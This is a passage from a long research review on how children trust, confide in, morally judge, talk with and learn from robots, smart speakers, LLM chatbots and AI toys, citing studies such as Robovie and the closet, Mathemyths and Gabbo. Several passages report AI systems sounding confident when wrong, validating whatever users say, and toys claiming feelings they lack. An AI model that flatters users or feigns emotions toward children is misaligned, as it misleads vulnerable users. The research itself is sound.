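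Children also show another kind of trust in a machine when they tell it something private. Williams and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Cindy Bethel and colleagues in which a robot or an adult prompted children to reveal a secret. The children were as likely to tell the robot as the adult, and needed a similar amount of prompting. PsyPost reports that in the 2024 study of three- to six-year-olds, children tended to choose the robot over the human to share secrets with, particularly when the robot had been the reliable informant.

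Neither result shows how much children would really disclose. The secret in Bethel's experiment was pretend, so the children lost nothing by telling it, and the children in Stower's study only said whom they would choose. Still, naming objects correctly seems to have made a robot more attractive as a confidant, even though it has nothing to do with keeping secrets.

Whether a child trusts a talking toy too much with a secret depends on what happens to the information. The toy could answer every question correctly and still send a recording of her voice to its manufacturer or let her parents read what she said. If she tells it a secret because it seems kind, she is judging its character without considering the system behind it. She may also think a machine is safe because it has no friends to gossip with, which would be reasonable if the toy were offline. To find out which mistake children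 make, researchers could ask them who else might learn the secret, then tell them the toy is online and see whether they still want to share it.

### Whether children notice fluent, confident errors

Young children pay attention to how sure an informant seems, but according to Young, they learn from confident adults only if the confidence has proved justified. Flanagan and colleagues cite research in which preschoolers kept trusting a person who admitted not knowing some things but was confident about others. Such a person's confidence helps a child tell which answers to accept.

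Scripted voice assistants gave a crude version of the same signal by often saying "I don't know". MIT Technology Review reports that they did this when children asked about Santa or the tooth fairy. Children found the assistants less trustworthy as a result. That judgment was a little unfair, because designers had programmed the assistants to avoid the subject, but the answer at least gave children a reason to ask someone else.

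LLMs give this signal less dependably. Jaidka and Cai explain that standard tests reward a confident guess more than an admission of uncertainty, so a chatbot may sound as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. Adults cope with this badly. In one experiment they describe, people in the United States and India who looked up political information through a chatbot felt more confident than people who received a list of results. Those whose chatbot used a search system based on GPT-4o also became worse at recognising misinformation. Links to sources don't seem to help much, since a study of 900 American adults found that they clicked on a source cited in an AI summary in only 1% of visits. A five-year-old talking to a toy usually has no links and could not read the sources.

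Results from adults don't show what children do, and children might be warier, as the six- and seven-year-olds in Flanagan's game were. But the robot experiments gave children a lot of help in noticing mistakes, which a chatbot at home does not. The children already knew what a hairbrush was, or heard a buzzer after each wrong answer, or had a second informant who disagreed. They were using that help when they stopped trusting a robot after two mistakes. The study with the red panda Fluffo doesn't show how children would treat a chatbot at home either, because a researcher checked each line the LLM wrote before the children heard it.

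In the selective-trust procedure, a child can sensibly assume that an informant who is right about familiar things will be right about unfamiliar ones. This assumption can mislead her with an LLM. A chatbot will almost always be right about things she can check, such as what a dog is or what two and two make, and is more likely to be wrong about obscure things she has no way to check. Jaidka and Cai mention a study in which legal experts found gaps in ChatGPT's answers that other readers were likely to miss. A young child is in the position of those other readers on nearly every subject, so a chatbot may seem very reliable to her while making mistakes she never notices. The risk probably grows with use, since Oh, Zhang and Xu found that children gradually ask a chatbot for more help and information.

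Researchers could test whether children know when to doubt a chatbot by giving them one that is right about everything the children know and sometimes wrong about things they don't. Suppose it answers ten unfamiliar questions and gets eight right. A girl who believes all ten answers trusts it too much. A boy who believes eight, including both wrong ones, has the right amount of trust overall but can't tell which answers to doubt. If the chatbot says "I'm not sure" before its wrong answers and the boy starts to doubt those two, he could already use a warning but hadn't been given one.

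## Whether children think an AI can be wronged

Philosophers say that something has moral standing if it matters for its own sake. A person does, and most people would say the same of a dog. A car matters only because it matters to somebody, so someone who scratches a parked car wrongs the owner, not the car. Since many children think that robots have feelings, they may also think that people can wrong a robot. To find out, psychologists have shown children somebody treating a robot badly and then asked them about it.

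### Robovie and the closet

Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, introduced 90 American children, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15, to a wheeled robot called Robovie. For 15 minutes, Robovie showed each child an aquarium, talked about the ocean, asked for a hug (94% gave one) and played a guessing game. Hidden people controlled Robovie, so it could do far more than any robot of the time could on its own.

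During Robovie's turn to guess, a second experimenter came in and told it to go into the closet because nobody needed it any more. Robovie objected that this wasn't fair, as it hadn't had enough chances to guess. "You're just a robot," the experimenter answered. "It doesn't matter to you." Robovie said that this hurt its feelings, and that it was scared of being alone in the dark. The experimenter put it in the closet anyway. Each child then answered questions for 50 minutes:

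| Answer | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% | 60% |
| It was wrong to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% | 54% |
| Robovie was right that stopping its turn was unfair | 90% | 100% | 73% | 88% |
| A person can't own Robovie | 13% | 20% | 10% | 14% |
| A person can't sell Robovie | 17% | 12% | 3% | 11% |
| Robovie should be paid if it teaches all day | 50% | 50% | 24% | 42% |
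| Robovie should be allowed to vote | 53% | 27% | 20% | 33% |

Almost all the children (98%) said it would be wrong to put a person in the closet in a similar situation, and all said it would be fine to put a broom there. Their judgments about Robovie fell in between, and Kahn and colleagues connect this result with their proposal that such robots form a new category.

Children passed a stricter test only if they said that putting Robovie in the closet was wrong, said it would be wrong even in a country where people do it all the time, and gave a reason based on fairness to Robovie or its wellbeing. Thirty-one per cent passed, compared with 74% when the same questions were about a person. The test therefore misses some children who think the victim matters.

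Most children wanted Robovie to be treated fairly, even though a person could buy and sell it. People also buy and sell dogs but think it wrong to kick one. In a 2019 study by Sommer and colleagues, children aged four to ten thought it as wrong to hurt a dog as to hurt a child, but worse to give away a child than a dog. Children judge ownership separately from protection from harm, so the low figures for ownership don't show that they saw Robovie as a mere object.

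Kahn and colleagues then tried to remove human interests from the question by describing an Earth with no people, only robots like Robovie, on which aliens land. Now 63% said it would be wrong to sell Robovie, and 79% said it would be wrong to crush it for recycling. Children may value robots for their own sake once no owner is involved, or they may have thought that the aliens had no right to take what they found.

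The main weakness of the experiment is that every child heard Robovie protest. The robot told the children that it had feelings and was being treated unfairly, and the interviewer then asked whether they agreed. Without a comparison group whose robot went quietly into the closet, we can't tell how much of their concern came from the protest. A hidden operator controlled Robovie, but 81% of the children rejected the suggestion that a person at a computer was doing so. An LLM could now produce a similar protest without an operator, which makes the missing comparison more important than it was in 2012.

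### Different reasons for the same answer

Eight of the 90 children scored high on the moral questions even though they credited Robovie with little mental life and didn't see it as much of a friend. They presumably had reasons that did not depend on its feelings. A child who says that it is wrong to hit a robot could have at least four kinds of reason, and different facts should change her mind in each case:

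| Reason | What she might say | What should change her mind |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | "It would hurt him." | Learning that the robot can't feel |
| Property or usefulness | "It'll break, and it cost a lot." | Learning that the owner is about to scrap it |
| Rules | "You're not allowed to hit." | An adult giving permission |
| Her own character | "I don't want to be mean." | Perhaps nothing about the robot at all |

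Only the first reason implies that the robot itself has been wronged. In *Empathy or Utility*, Oh, Zhang and Xu (2025) looked for such differences in younger children. They randomly assigned 80 children aged four to eight to make up stories with either a human or an AI partner, then asked how people should treat that partner and why. Children in both groups thought that they should treat the partner well. Those with a human partner appealed to the partner's feelings and needs, while those with an AI partner wanted to keep it working and denied that it had feelings or basic physical needs. They published only a short abstract, which doesn't give the share of children who offered each reason, so it is unclear how sharp the contrast was.

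Shen (2015), in *Children’s Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot*, found both kinds of reason among 120 children aged eight to nine or 14 to 15. Half met Momo, a small robot then on sale to families, and the other half met the same character as a face on a smartphone. Momo ran on its own software and often misunderstood what people said. After it gave the wrong answer five times, a visitor said "This is frustrating!" and hit it on the head with a book. Momo looked dazed and said it had lost some of its memory.

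All the younger children and 90% of the older ones said it was wrong to hit the robot. Shen then applied a test much like the one in the Robovie study, counting only children who objected for Momo's sake. Among the younger children, 93% passed for the robot and 47% for the face on the phone, compared with 43% and 17% of the teenagers. Children may therefore be less protective of a chatbot than of a robot, although the robot had also danced and shaken hands, which the phone couldn't do.

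Children who say it is wrong to hit an object may not think the object itself is wronged. In the group that met the robot, 70% of the eight- and nine-year-olds said it was wrong to hit an ordinary mobile phone, but only one child objected for the phone's sake. Many of those who did not object for Momo's sake still thought hitting it was fairly serious, mostly because it would damage somebody's property.

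Some teenagers objected for Momo's sake even though they fully accepted that it was a machine. One 14-year-old argued that even if "this code is making them feel sad, then they are still sad". Some adults hold the same philosophical position, so more technical knowledge would not necessarily change that teenager's mind.

It is still unclear why Shen's eight-year-olds talked about feelings while Oh's slightly younger children talked about usefulness. Perhaps children think about a machine's usefulness while it works normally and start to think about its feelings when they see it seem to suffer. The machines also differed, so a test of this explanation would need to use one machine and vary only what happens to it.

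Reasons about one's own character have received the least attention. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 201 participants films of people physically mistreating robots and found that some participants based their reasoning on character. This was not a study of children, and the studies of children described here don't report how often children reason this way.

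### Robots compared with people, toys and rocks

Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2025), in *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, compared several kinds of victim directly. In their first experiment, 116 children aged four to 13 heard about a boy who pushed Drew over and called him a mean name. Drew was another boy, a robot or a toy bear, depending on the group. The researchers gave 156 adults the same stories. These are the average answers on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 3 ("a lot"):

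| Victim | How much it hurt Drew, according to children | How much trouble the culprit deserved, according to children | How much it hurt Drew, according to adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boy | 2.78 | 2.58 | 2.27 |
| Robot | 2.40 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| Toy bear | 2.04 | 1.56 | 0.86 |

Children's answers about the robot and the boy differed much less than adults' did. But the children also said the toy bear was hurt a fair amount, which suggests that some were going along with the story. Their answers about punishment may be more informative, because there they treated the robot like the boy and clearly distinguished both from the bear.

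In another experiment, 148 children aged five to ten judged whether each act was okay. Older children were more willing than younger ones to excuse harm to the robot. Children's views about whether the victim could feel hunger and fear predicted their answers better than their views about its self-control and sense of right and wrong. This fits the idea that children become less protective of robots as they stop believing that robots have feelings, but it doesn't show that one change causes the other. Reinecke and colleagues also acknowledge that children who objected to harming the robot might have been objecting to damage to somebody's property.

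They also tested whether children would give up something for a robot. Each child had four tokens to exchange for a prize and could share them with the boy, the robot, the bear or a rock. On average, children gave the robot about as much as they gave the boy, with no statistically reliable difference. But some children gave tokens to the rock. An experimenter was watching, so children may have shared partly to impress the adult.

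The decline with age does not appear in every study. Sommer and colleagues placed a box over various things and asked children whether this was acceptable. According to the summary of their results in *When it is ok to give the Robot Less* (Ayalon, Hok and colleagues, 2023), robots ranked below living things and above objects. Older children were more accepting of harm to objects and animal-like robots, but their concern for humanoid robots stayed about the same.

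Ayalon and colleagues studied unfairness without any material loss. They told 273 children aged four to nine about a person with one item left over, who could give it to a particular child or throw it away, and who gave it to the child. The other recipient, either a second child or a robot, could not have received the item, so it could only complain about unequal treatment. Participants thought this was fairer when the robot missed out. In the second of two experiments, they also expected the robot to be less upset than a child, and this difference was larger among older participants. Together with the finding that 88% agreed with Robovie's complaint, this suggests that children don't automatically expect a robot to care about fairness, though they may accept that it does when it says so.

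Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?*, asked Chinese five- and six-year-olds about a vehicle heading towards a group or an individual. The children chose whether to divert it towards somebody else, then rated how appropriate their choice was from 1 to 7. In the study on morality, 38 children rated saving well-behaved robots about as highly as saving well-behaved people. When those saved had hurt others, the children gave people slightly higher ratings, by half a point at most. Each dilemma involved only people or only robots, so the children never had to choose between them, and the ratings don't show that preschoolers value robots' lives almost as much as human lives.

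### Whether to teach children to be kind to machines

Adults who want children to be kind to machines mainly worry that cruelty will carry over to people and animals. Most don't claim that the machines can suffer. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2019), the robot ethicist Kate Darling warns that violence towards lifelike robots could desensitise people if they subconsciously confuse "lifelike" with "alive". In the University of Michigan's *Can Alexa turn your kid into a brat?* (2017), the paediatrician Jenny Radesky gives a simpler explanation, that a child who gets a laugh by being rude to Alexa may try it elsewhere. She adds that nobody yet knows whether this happens.

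A second argument concerns character. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Alexa, teach my child to be polite, please* accepts that gadgets lack human dignity but cites Aristotle's view that our actions form our character. *Sympathy for Dolores* denies that robots have rights but argues from virtue ethics that they deserve some moral consideration. A third argument, in *Improving the acceptability of social robots* (2023), is that abusing a robot may harm people who see it happen. Its evidence comes from people who saw others bullied at work or school, so applying it to robots is a guess.

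Opponents worry that such lessons teach something false. In Nautilus' *Don't Worry If Your Kids Aren't Polite to Alexa* (2022), the education scholar Jordan Shapiro says that children can tell a device from a person and switch between ways of speaking. He doesn't want his own children to think they owe a "please" to "a surveillance system". In *The march of the robot dogs*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues more generally that people have a weak duty to themselves to see the world accurately, and that sentimental attachment to a robot pet violates this duty.

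Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, argues that cruelty to a robot is a real vice that reveals something bad about the person, but that kindness to one deserves no praise, partly because it may rest on self-deception. Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, replies that virtue and vice should be judged by the same standard. If virtue requires practical understanding, so does cruelty, since a person has to know a robot's weak points to harm it deliberately.

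For children, much of this dispute depends on the reason an adult gives for not hitting a robot. An adult who says "Don't hit the robot, it'll be sad" may teach a child something false about the machine, but one who says "Don't hit it, it belongs to your sister" or "We don't hit when we're angry" does not. Sparrow's point about self-deception therefore counts against only the first reason.

Researchers have studied what children think of harming robots far more than how harming robots affects children. *Young Children's Indiscriminate Helping Behavior Toward a Humanoid Robot* (2020) notes that it is unclear whether children would apply what they learn from robots to living beings. Kahn and colleagues cite research on violent video games as evidence of carry-over, but psychologists still dispute the size of that effect, and shooting at characters on a screen is not much like shouting at a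 smart speaker. A useful trial would give some children the lesson about the robot's feelings, some the lesson about anger and some no lesson, then observe how they treat a younger child and ask what they think the robot can feel. Supporters of kindness lessons should expect gentler behaviour, opponents should expect more false beliefs, particularly after the lesson about the robot's feelings, and both predictions could be correct.

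Kahn and colleagues see a similar dilemma for designers. A robot that accepts any treatment may teach a child that she can order a companion around, but a robot that protests, as Robovie did, claims feelings it doesn't have. They offer no easy answer, but a robot could resist without claiming to have feelings. It could refuse a fourth game because another child is waiting, or stop responding while a child hits it and explain that hitting can break its arm.

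## Conversation and learning with an AI partner

Young children learn much of their language by talking with other people, which also teaches them how others think. If they spend some of that time talking to machines instead, they might miss some of this practice or pick up habits that don't suit talking with people, but they might also learn something from the machine. To find out, researchers have paired some children with a machine and others with an adult, and compared what the children said and learned.

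### How children talk to a speaker and to an adult

Ying Xu and colleagues (2021) studied children aged three to six as they listened to *Three Bears in a Boat*, a picture book about bears who break their mother's seashell and sail off to find another. A Google Home Mini read the story to 33 children, pausing nine times to ask a question, and an adult followed the same script with another 31. Six of the questions were easy, such as "What did the bears break?", and three required the child to infer or summarise something, such as how the bears searched for the seashell.

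Children in both groups answered easy questions in about three words. On harder questions, those talking with the adult averaged 7.8 words and those talking with the smart speaker averaged 5.8. The children with the adult also kept closer to the subject. But both groups answered about half the questions correctly, so the children with the speaker seem to have understood the story as well, though they said less about it. They also pronounced their words slightly more clearly. Cohn and colleagues found something similar in school-age children, who raised their pitch when they talked to Alexa, perhaps because they expected a machine to have trouble hearing them.

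The gap is wider when nobody asks the child questions. In Xu, Aubele and Vigil's *Dialogue with a conversational agent promotes children’s story comprehension via enhancing engagement* (2022), some children heard the story without questions. They commented on it in 9% of five-second segments when an adult was reading and in 3% when a smart speaker was. They also talked to the adult more about other things. In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Different but complementary* (2024), Xu argues that the parts of a conversation that children lead themselves do most for their development, and that AI still does too little to encourage them.

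Children might say less to a smart speaker because they think of it as a machine, or just because it doesn't look at them and nod. In *Differences between human- and robot-directed speech and communication?* (Gampe and Zahner-Ritter, 2021), 50 five-year-olds talked remotely with a partner called Sila during a treasure hunt. The researchers told some of the children that Sila was a robot voice assistant and others that she was a human, which helps to separate the two explanations.

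Gampe, Zahner-Ritter and colleagues (2023) found in *How children speak with their voice assistant Sila* that children did more "grounding" with a human partner, which means checking or confirming that both sides have understood, for example by saying "OK, the red one". After Sila made deliberate mistakes, children who believed they were talking to a voice assistant were less likely to carry on the conversation, while the others were more forgiving. Both groups talked remotely to a partner called Sila, so their beliefs about Sila probably account for at least part of the difference.

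What the partner says matters as well. *Mathemyths* (2024) describes a system built on GPT-4 that makes up stories with children aged four to eight. Children answered "I don't know" or something similar to 9.9% of its questions, compared with 1.8% of a human storyteller's. But the system asked how the characters could use a cloud to speed up their journey, whereas a researcher in that role asked how they could get through a traffic circle faster. The cloud question might have puzzled the children just as much if an adult had asked it.

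Children also adjust to a machine as they get to know it. Xu, He and Levine (2024) compared an agent that responded to what children said with one that gave the same vague feedback whatever they said. Children were about equally responsive to both at first, but later in the session they were more responsive to the agent that responded to their answers. An LLM that follows a conversation well may therefore get children to respond more than the 2019 speaker that read about the bears did, though probably still less than a person would.

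### When the machine mishears

In one *Mathemyths* story, a child said "knight" and the system interpreted it as "night", so the child explained, "A knight with a sword." Linguists call this a repair. To make one, a child has to notice that her listener has misunderstood, work out what the listener thinks she said, and find a clearer way to say what she meant. Toddlers get plenty of practice because even their parents often misunderstand them.

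Li, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *I Said Knight, Not Night!*, looked at how often children do this with an AI. They randomly assigned 71 American children aged four to eight to make up two stories with either a GPT-4 storyteller, which spoke through a smart speaker, or an adult. (Some of these children may also have taken part in the *Mathemyths* study.) Over about 1,360 exchanges, children had 105 breakdowns with the AI and 74 with the adult. This is how they responded:

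| Child's response to a breakdown | With the AI | With the adult |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated what she had said | 4 | 30 |
| Corrected her partner | 8 | 14 |
| Asked her partner to clarify | 24 | 14 |
| Went along with the mistake | 9 | 0 |
| Did not attempt a repair | 60 | 16 |

Li and colleagues count going along with a mistake as a kind of repair. For example, when one child said "Perhaps", the AI heard "a hat" and asked what colour it was. The child smiled awkwardly and answered "Yellow." This keeps the conversation going but leaves the misunderstanding in place. If such cases are not counted, children tried to repair 34% of breakdowns with the AI and 78% with the adult.

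Children who talk to AI a lot could miss many chances to practise making themselves understood. *Rethinking Young Children's Social Information Processing*, a theoretical paper without new data, argues that AI assistants tend to validate what users say, so a child who got used to them might interpret and respond to people differently. A friend, by contrast, will usually tell a child if they think her idea for a story is silly.

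But not correcting the speaker about the hat may also have been sensible. The mistake mattered little, and a child who has used voice assistants may have learned that repeating herself doesn't help. Children do persist with a machine when they want something from it. Mavrina and colleagues (2022) recorded a child asking Alexa for the most agile animal in the world. Alexa named the most venomous one, so the child repeated the question several times and then tried a shorter version. On this view, a child who corrects her grandmother but not a speaker shows that she can tell the two apart and knows when correcting is worth the effort.

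The partners' behaviour might explain part of the difference. Children repeated themselves 30 times with the adult and only four times with the AI, perhaps because the adult looked puzzled or asked them to say it again, while the AI carried on with the wrong word. Unclear speech also caused 66% of the breakdowns with the AI but 43% with the adult, and children were more often distracted with the adult. Li and colleagues do not compare repair rates for the same kind of breakdown. If an LLM that asked "Did you say *hat*?" got as many corrections as an adult does, the problem would lie in its design rather than in how children regard machines.

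Before the stories, the children answered questions about whether animals, robots and natural things such as trees have minds. Those who saw more mind in these things attempted more repairs. According to the abstract, this link was more pronounced with the AI, but the difference between partners was not statistically reliable (p = 0.391). The result therefore doesn't show that children correct a machine because they think it has a mind. Children who say yes to many of these questions may just be more talkative or more interested in other minds.

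Whether this affects development depends on how children later talk with people. Children who talk to AI every day should repair misunderstandings with friends and parents less often, or less well, than other children if they are losing practice, but just as often if they are only distinguishing between AI and human partners. Neither Li's study nor Gampe's followed the children long enough to find out.

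### Whether habits carry over to people

Parents often worry that children who are rude to Alexa will become ruder to people. Observing this properly would take months or years, so in *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021) instead tested whether 22 American children aged five to ten would use a made-up word with people after a machine taught it to them.

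A cartoon character on a tablet, controlled by a hidden researcher, told each child that it sometimes began to speak very slowly and that saying "bungo" would speed it up again. All the children learned to do this, 14 of them without a reminder. Then a second character, the child's parent (by arrangement with the researchers), and a researcher the child didn't know each slowed down in turn, without mentioning the word. Parents repeated the test at home within a day.

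| Who slowed down | Children who said "bungo" |
|---|---|
| A second cartoon character | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| Their parent, in the laboratory | 13 of 19 (68%) |
| An unfamiliar researcher | 4 of 22 (18%) |
| Their parent, at home (according to the parent) | 11 of 20 (55%) |

Children said the word to the characters matter-of-factly, but 11 of the 13 who used it with a parent in the laboratory did so playfully. One girl laughed and told her mother "You're not a robot, mama!" before trying it, and several parents later described the word as a private joke. When the researcher asked a question very slowly, most children waited politely for it to end. The children had learned a word from a machine and could use it elsewhere, but they also seemed to know it was odd to say to a person.

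The study provides very little evidence about lasting habits. It had no comparison group that learned "bungo" from a person, so we can't tell whether it mattered that the teacher was a machine. The parents also imitated the characters' strange way of talking only minutes after the children had practised the response, which came close to prompting them to use it. The researcher always came last and slowed down for only three questions, so unfamiliarity may not be the only reason children held back.

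The "bungo" study reveals even less about politeness, because the word is neither polite nor rude and doesn't replace anything that children already say. To become ruder to people, a child would have to drop a habit that adults have taught her for years and still insist on. Hiniker told GeekWire that many factors affect how children treat other people, and that it is too simple to assume that everything they learn from a device will carry over to how they treat people. Many children also seem to think that manners apply to machines. Children in Andries and Robertson's Scottish study, for example, believed it was wrong to be rude to voice assistants.

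Some companies have responded to parents' worries by making assistants praise children who say "please". Mandagere (2020) followed five families who used such a feature, and the parents reported that their children, aged 5 to 13, became more polite. But the study had no comparison group, and parents who know a study is about politeness may notice polite behavior more or encourage it themselves. Bonfert and colleagues (2018) found that college students spoke more politely to an assistant that refused rude requests. The students may just have learned which words made the assistant work, as the children did with "bungo".

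### What children learn from talking to a machine

There is better evidence that children can learn from conversations with a machine, at least in the short term. The study of the three bears used dialogic reading, in which the reader asks questions about a story and builds on the child's answers. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned 117 children to four groups. An adult or the speaker read the story, either with the nine questions or straight through. The children then answered different questions about the story, for a maximum of 23 points. These are the average scores:

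| Reader | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 9.9 | 11.2 |
| Smart speaker | 8.7 | 11.6 |

After adjusting for age, vocabulary and experience with voice assistants, Xu and colleagues estimate that the questions raised scores by 0.51 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), enough to move an average child ahead of about 70% of the children who heard no questions. The benefit did not differ reliably between the adult and the speaker, but with about 30 children in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. In the 2021 paper, which compared three groups, children who had answered the speaker's questions scored 0.2 standard deviations lower than those who had answered the adult's, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). The sizes and vocabulary scores of those three groups match in both papers, so the papers apparently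 describe the same children, and the second isn't a replication of the first.

The adult also followed the speaker's script and avoided extending the conversation, whereas a parent might have asked about the shells they found on holiday last summer. The speaker therefore matched an adult whose conversation was deliberately limited. In 2023 Xu's group used an AI character to encourage the kind of talk that the adult had avoided. The character, Rosita, speaks English and Spanish in an e-book and asks families to connect the story to their own lives. Parents and children responded by talking to each other about shared memories and daily life.

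*Parent-led vs. AI-guided dialogic reading* reports a randomised trial with 67 children aged five to eight who were learning English as a foreign language. Children who read an e-book with an LLM agent understood the story better than those who read with a parent, and did about as well on vocabulary and retelling. However, the agent was designed to ask questions and give hints, while the parents read as parents traditionally do. The agent may have had the better method, and parents who used the same questions might have done as well or better.

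Xu's team has also tested conversation during science programmes from PBS KIDS, an American public broadcaster's service for children. Children aged three to six who could talk with a character learned more science than children who only watched. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the character's replies from that of its questions and pauses. Television characters have long asked children questions, waited a few seconds and carried on regardless of the answer. Comparing the AI character with one of these would show how much its replies add.

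*Mathemyths* tested whether an LLM could teach mathematical words such as "estimate" and "equal" by using them in a story. For example, if two characters took an equal number of steps to reach some treasure, the system explained that both took the same number. Nineteen children made up two stories with the system and 16 did so with a trained adult, for about 12 minutes in total. The average score, out of 36 points, rose from 17.1 to 19.5 with the AI and from 16.2 to 18.3 with the adult. Both gains were slightly under a quarter of a standard deviation and did not differ reliably from each other (p = 0.912).

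Every child had a partner, and no comparison group took the test twice without making up stories, so we can't tell how much of the two-point gain came from having seen similar questions before. *Mathemyths* also reports that the AI was better at teaching definitions, since only the children who worked with it improved reliably on that part of the test. But they gained only 0.6 points out of six, and the researchers analysed the two groups separately instead of testing whether one gained more than the other.

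Researchers can use LLMs to test a design quickly without any children, but these tests don't show whether children learn. In *Designing Smarter Conversational Agents for Kids*, Figueiredo (2025) observed how Brazilian parents help nine- to 11-year-olds with schoolwork and gave an LLM a conversation plan based on those observations. In 1,200 simulated exchanges, the LLM asked better questions with the plan than without it, though a real child might still ignore the questions and ask for the answer.

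### Whether children learn because they treat it as a partner

Children in these studies answered the machines, and many enjoyed their company. But the bears study gives several reasons to doubt that treating the machines as social partners was why the children learned.

The children who heard the speaker read without questions scored lowest of all, even though they had first had a friendly chat with it about their favourite colour. Children also did not smile or laugh reliably more when they were asked questions. Although children talked less to the speaker than to the adult, they understood the story about as well. If learning depended heavily on treating the reader as a person, they should have understood less with the speaker.

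A simpler explanation is that the questions helped children think about the story and gave them more information about it. After a child said why the bears stopped at an island, for example, the reader explained the reason again, whether or not the child was right. The children who heard no questions also missed these explanations. A recorded quiz with the same explanations might have worked nearly as well.

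Xu and colleagues find that talk about the story partly accounts for the difference between the speaker's two groups. But they randomly assigned the questions and not how much the children talked. A child who is following the story well has more to say about it, so understanding could lead to talk as well as the other way round. Talking about a story also doesn't show that a child treats the reader as a person, since a girl can say "seashell" to what she regards as a quiz machine.

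Experiments that vary a machine's social behaviour are more informative, but their results are mixed. Gordon and colleagues (2015) had 48 children aged three to eight play a story game with a robot that acted either enthusiastic about exploring or merely cooperative. Children explored more with the enthusiastic robot, but it also suggested new things to try, so the suggestions alone could have produced the effect. Elgarf and colleagues (2021) found no evidence that seven- and eight-year-olds told more creative stories with an agent that modelled creative storytelling than with one that didn't.

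Social partners may still matter for learning language in the first place. Nautilus' *When Kids Talk to Machines* argues that chatbots learn entirely from text, while children are built to learn from people who use language. The children in the bears study could already talk well, with a median vocabulary score higher than that of about 83% of children their age, and the study tested them on a single story they had just heard. A one-year-old who is learning her first words may well need someone who notices what she is looking at.

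An experiment could test whether social treatment helps children learn by keeping the questions and explanations identical and changing only how the machine presents itself. Half of the children would hear a character with a name and a favourite colour, and half would hear a plain voice that called itself a quiz. If both groups learned the same amount, designers would have little reason to give educational products a personality, especially if children also trust or confide in a friendly character more than they should.

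### AI tutors in schools and universities

Three randomised trials from 2026 tested AI tutors over longer periods, mostly with older students, and their results were mixed. For eight weeks in Sierra Leone, teachers led classes in using a tutor based on Google's Gemini. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) reports that maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than students there typically gain in a year. Students who were already doing well gained most, so a tutor like this could raise the average score while widening the gap between students.

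*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested Khan Academy's online lessons with an added AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The gains were small and similar to those from the lessons without the tutor, which is unsurprising because students seldom used it. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same course across 30 instructors at a US university. Access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Perhaps some students let the tutor do work they needed to do themselves. These results from adults may not apply to children.

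The trials differed in subject, age and software, so they can't show that the teachers in Sierra Leone caused the difference in results. But in both the bears study and *Mathemyths*, a researcher started the session, stayed nearby and kept it short, and the machine asked the child questions. At home, a child can use a chatbot alone, for as long as they like, and ask it for the answer instead of answering its questions.

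## Play, friendship and attachment with AI toys and companions

Companies sell many AI toys as friends for young children to play with. Children have long made friends with things that aren't people, so a child who says she loves a talking toy isn't necessarily doing anything new, though the toy's ability to answer her may be new.

### Teddy bears, television characters and toys that answer

Suppose a four-year-old loves a teddy bear, a cartoon dog on television and an AI toy. She decides what the teddy says and whether it is hungry, and she can end the game whenever she likes. The cartoon dog seems to talk to her, but a writer scripted the same lines for every viewer, and the show would carry on if she left the room. Researchers call her one-sided bond with the dog parasocial, a term Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced in 1956 to describe how audiences feel about people on television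 and radio. The AI toy responds to what she says and may bring it up again next week.

Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026), in *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships*, argue that children's interaction with AI toys and companions is no longer one-sided. The conversation does go both ways, but the affection may not, so "responsive" is a safer word for the bond than "mutual". For example, a toy can tell a child that it missed her while she was at school even if it is unable to miss anyone.

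In one of their examples, two children aged five and six named an AI toy Gremmy, tied a bow around its ear and put it to bed beside their stuffed animals, much as they might have done with any toy. But when its battery ran out, Gremmy told the five-year-old to find a charger, and he began searching the house. A child who pretends a teddy bear is hungry can feed it a wooden block, but Gremmy needed a real charger, and the toy, rather than the boy, prompted the search.

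Shah and Murphy-Reuter also cite the surgeon Dana Suskind's argument that children benefit from the friction in human relationships because they have to deal with disagreement and other people's needs. An AI toy has no hurt feelings for a child to repair. That is a good reason to study what children learn from such toys, but it isn't evidence that they learn less about people, and there is very little evidence either way. When the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital reviewed more than 30 policy documents and reports on children and AI, only about 5% of them, a few documents at most, dealt with relationships and attachment.

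### Three- to five-year-olds with Gabbo

In March 2026, Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson published the first report from AI in the Early Years, a year-long Cambridge project that focused on disadvantaged areas. According to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*, the researchers surveyed early-years educators and held focus groups and workshops with practitioners and 19 leaders of children's charities. They also filmed 14 children playing with a soft toy called Gabbo at children's centres in London, then interviewed each child and a parent, using drawing to help the conversation. Gabbo comes from the company Curio and contains an OpenAI chatbot, according to Sim in *AI-Powered Toys Spark Child ‘Psychological Safety’ Concerns*.

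Children hugged and kissed Gabbo and said they loved it, and one suggested a game of hide-and-seek. *A super-duper awesome pet*, a paper on the same kind of play sessions with three- to five-year-olds, reports that the children were also curious about what the toy could perceive and wanted to include other people in their play. However, Gabbo sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's, and it did not respond to children who interrupted.

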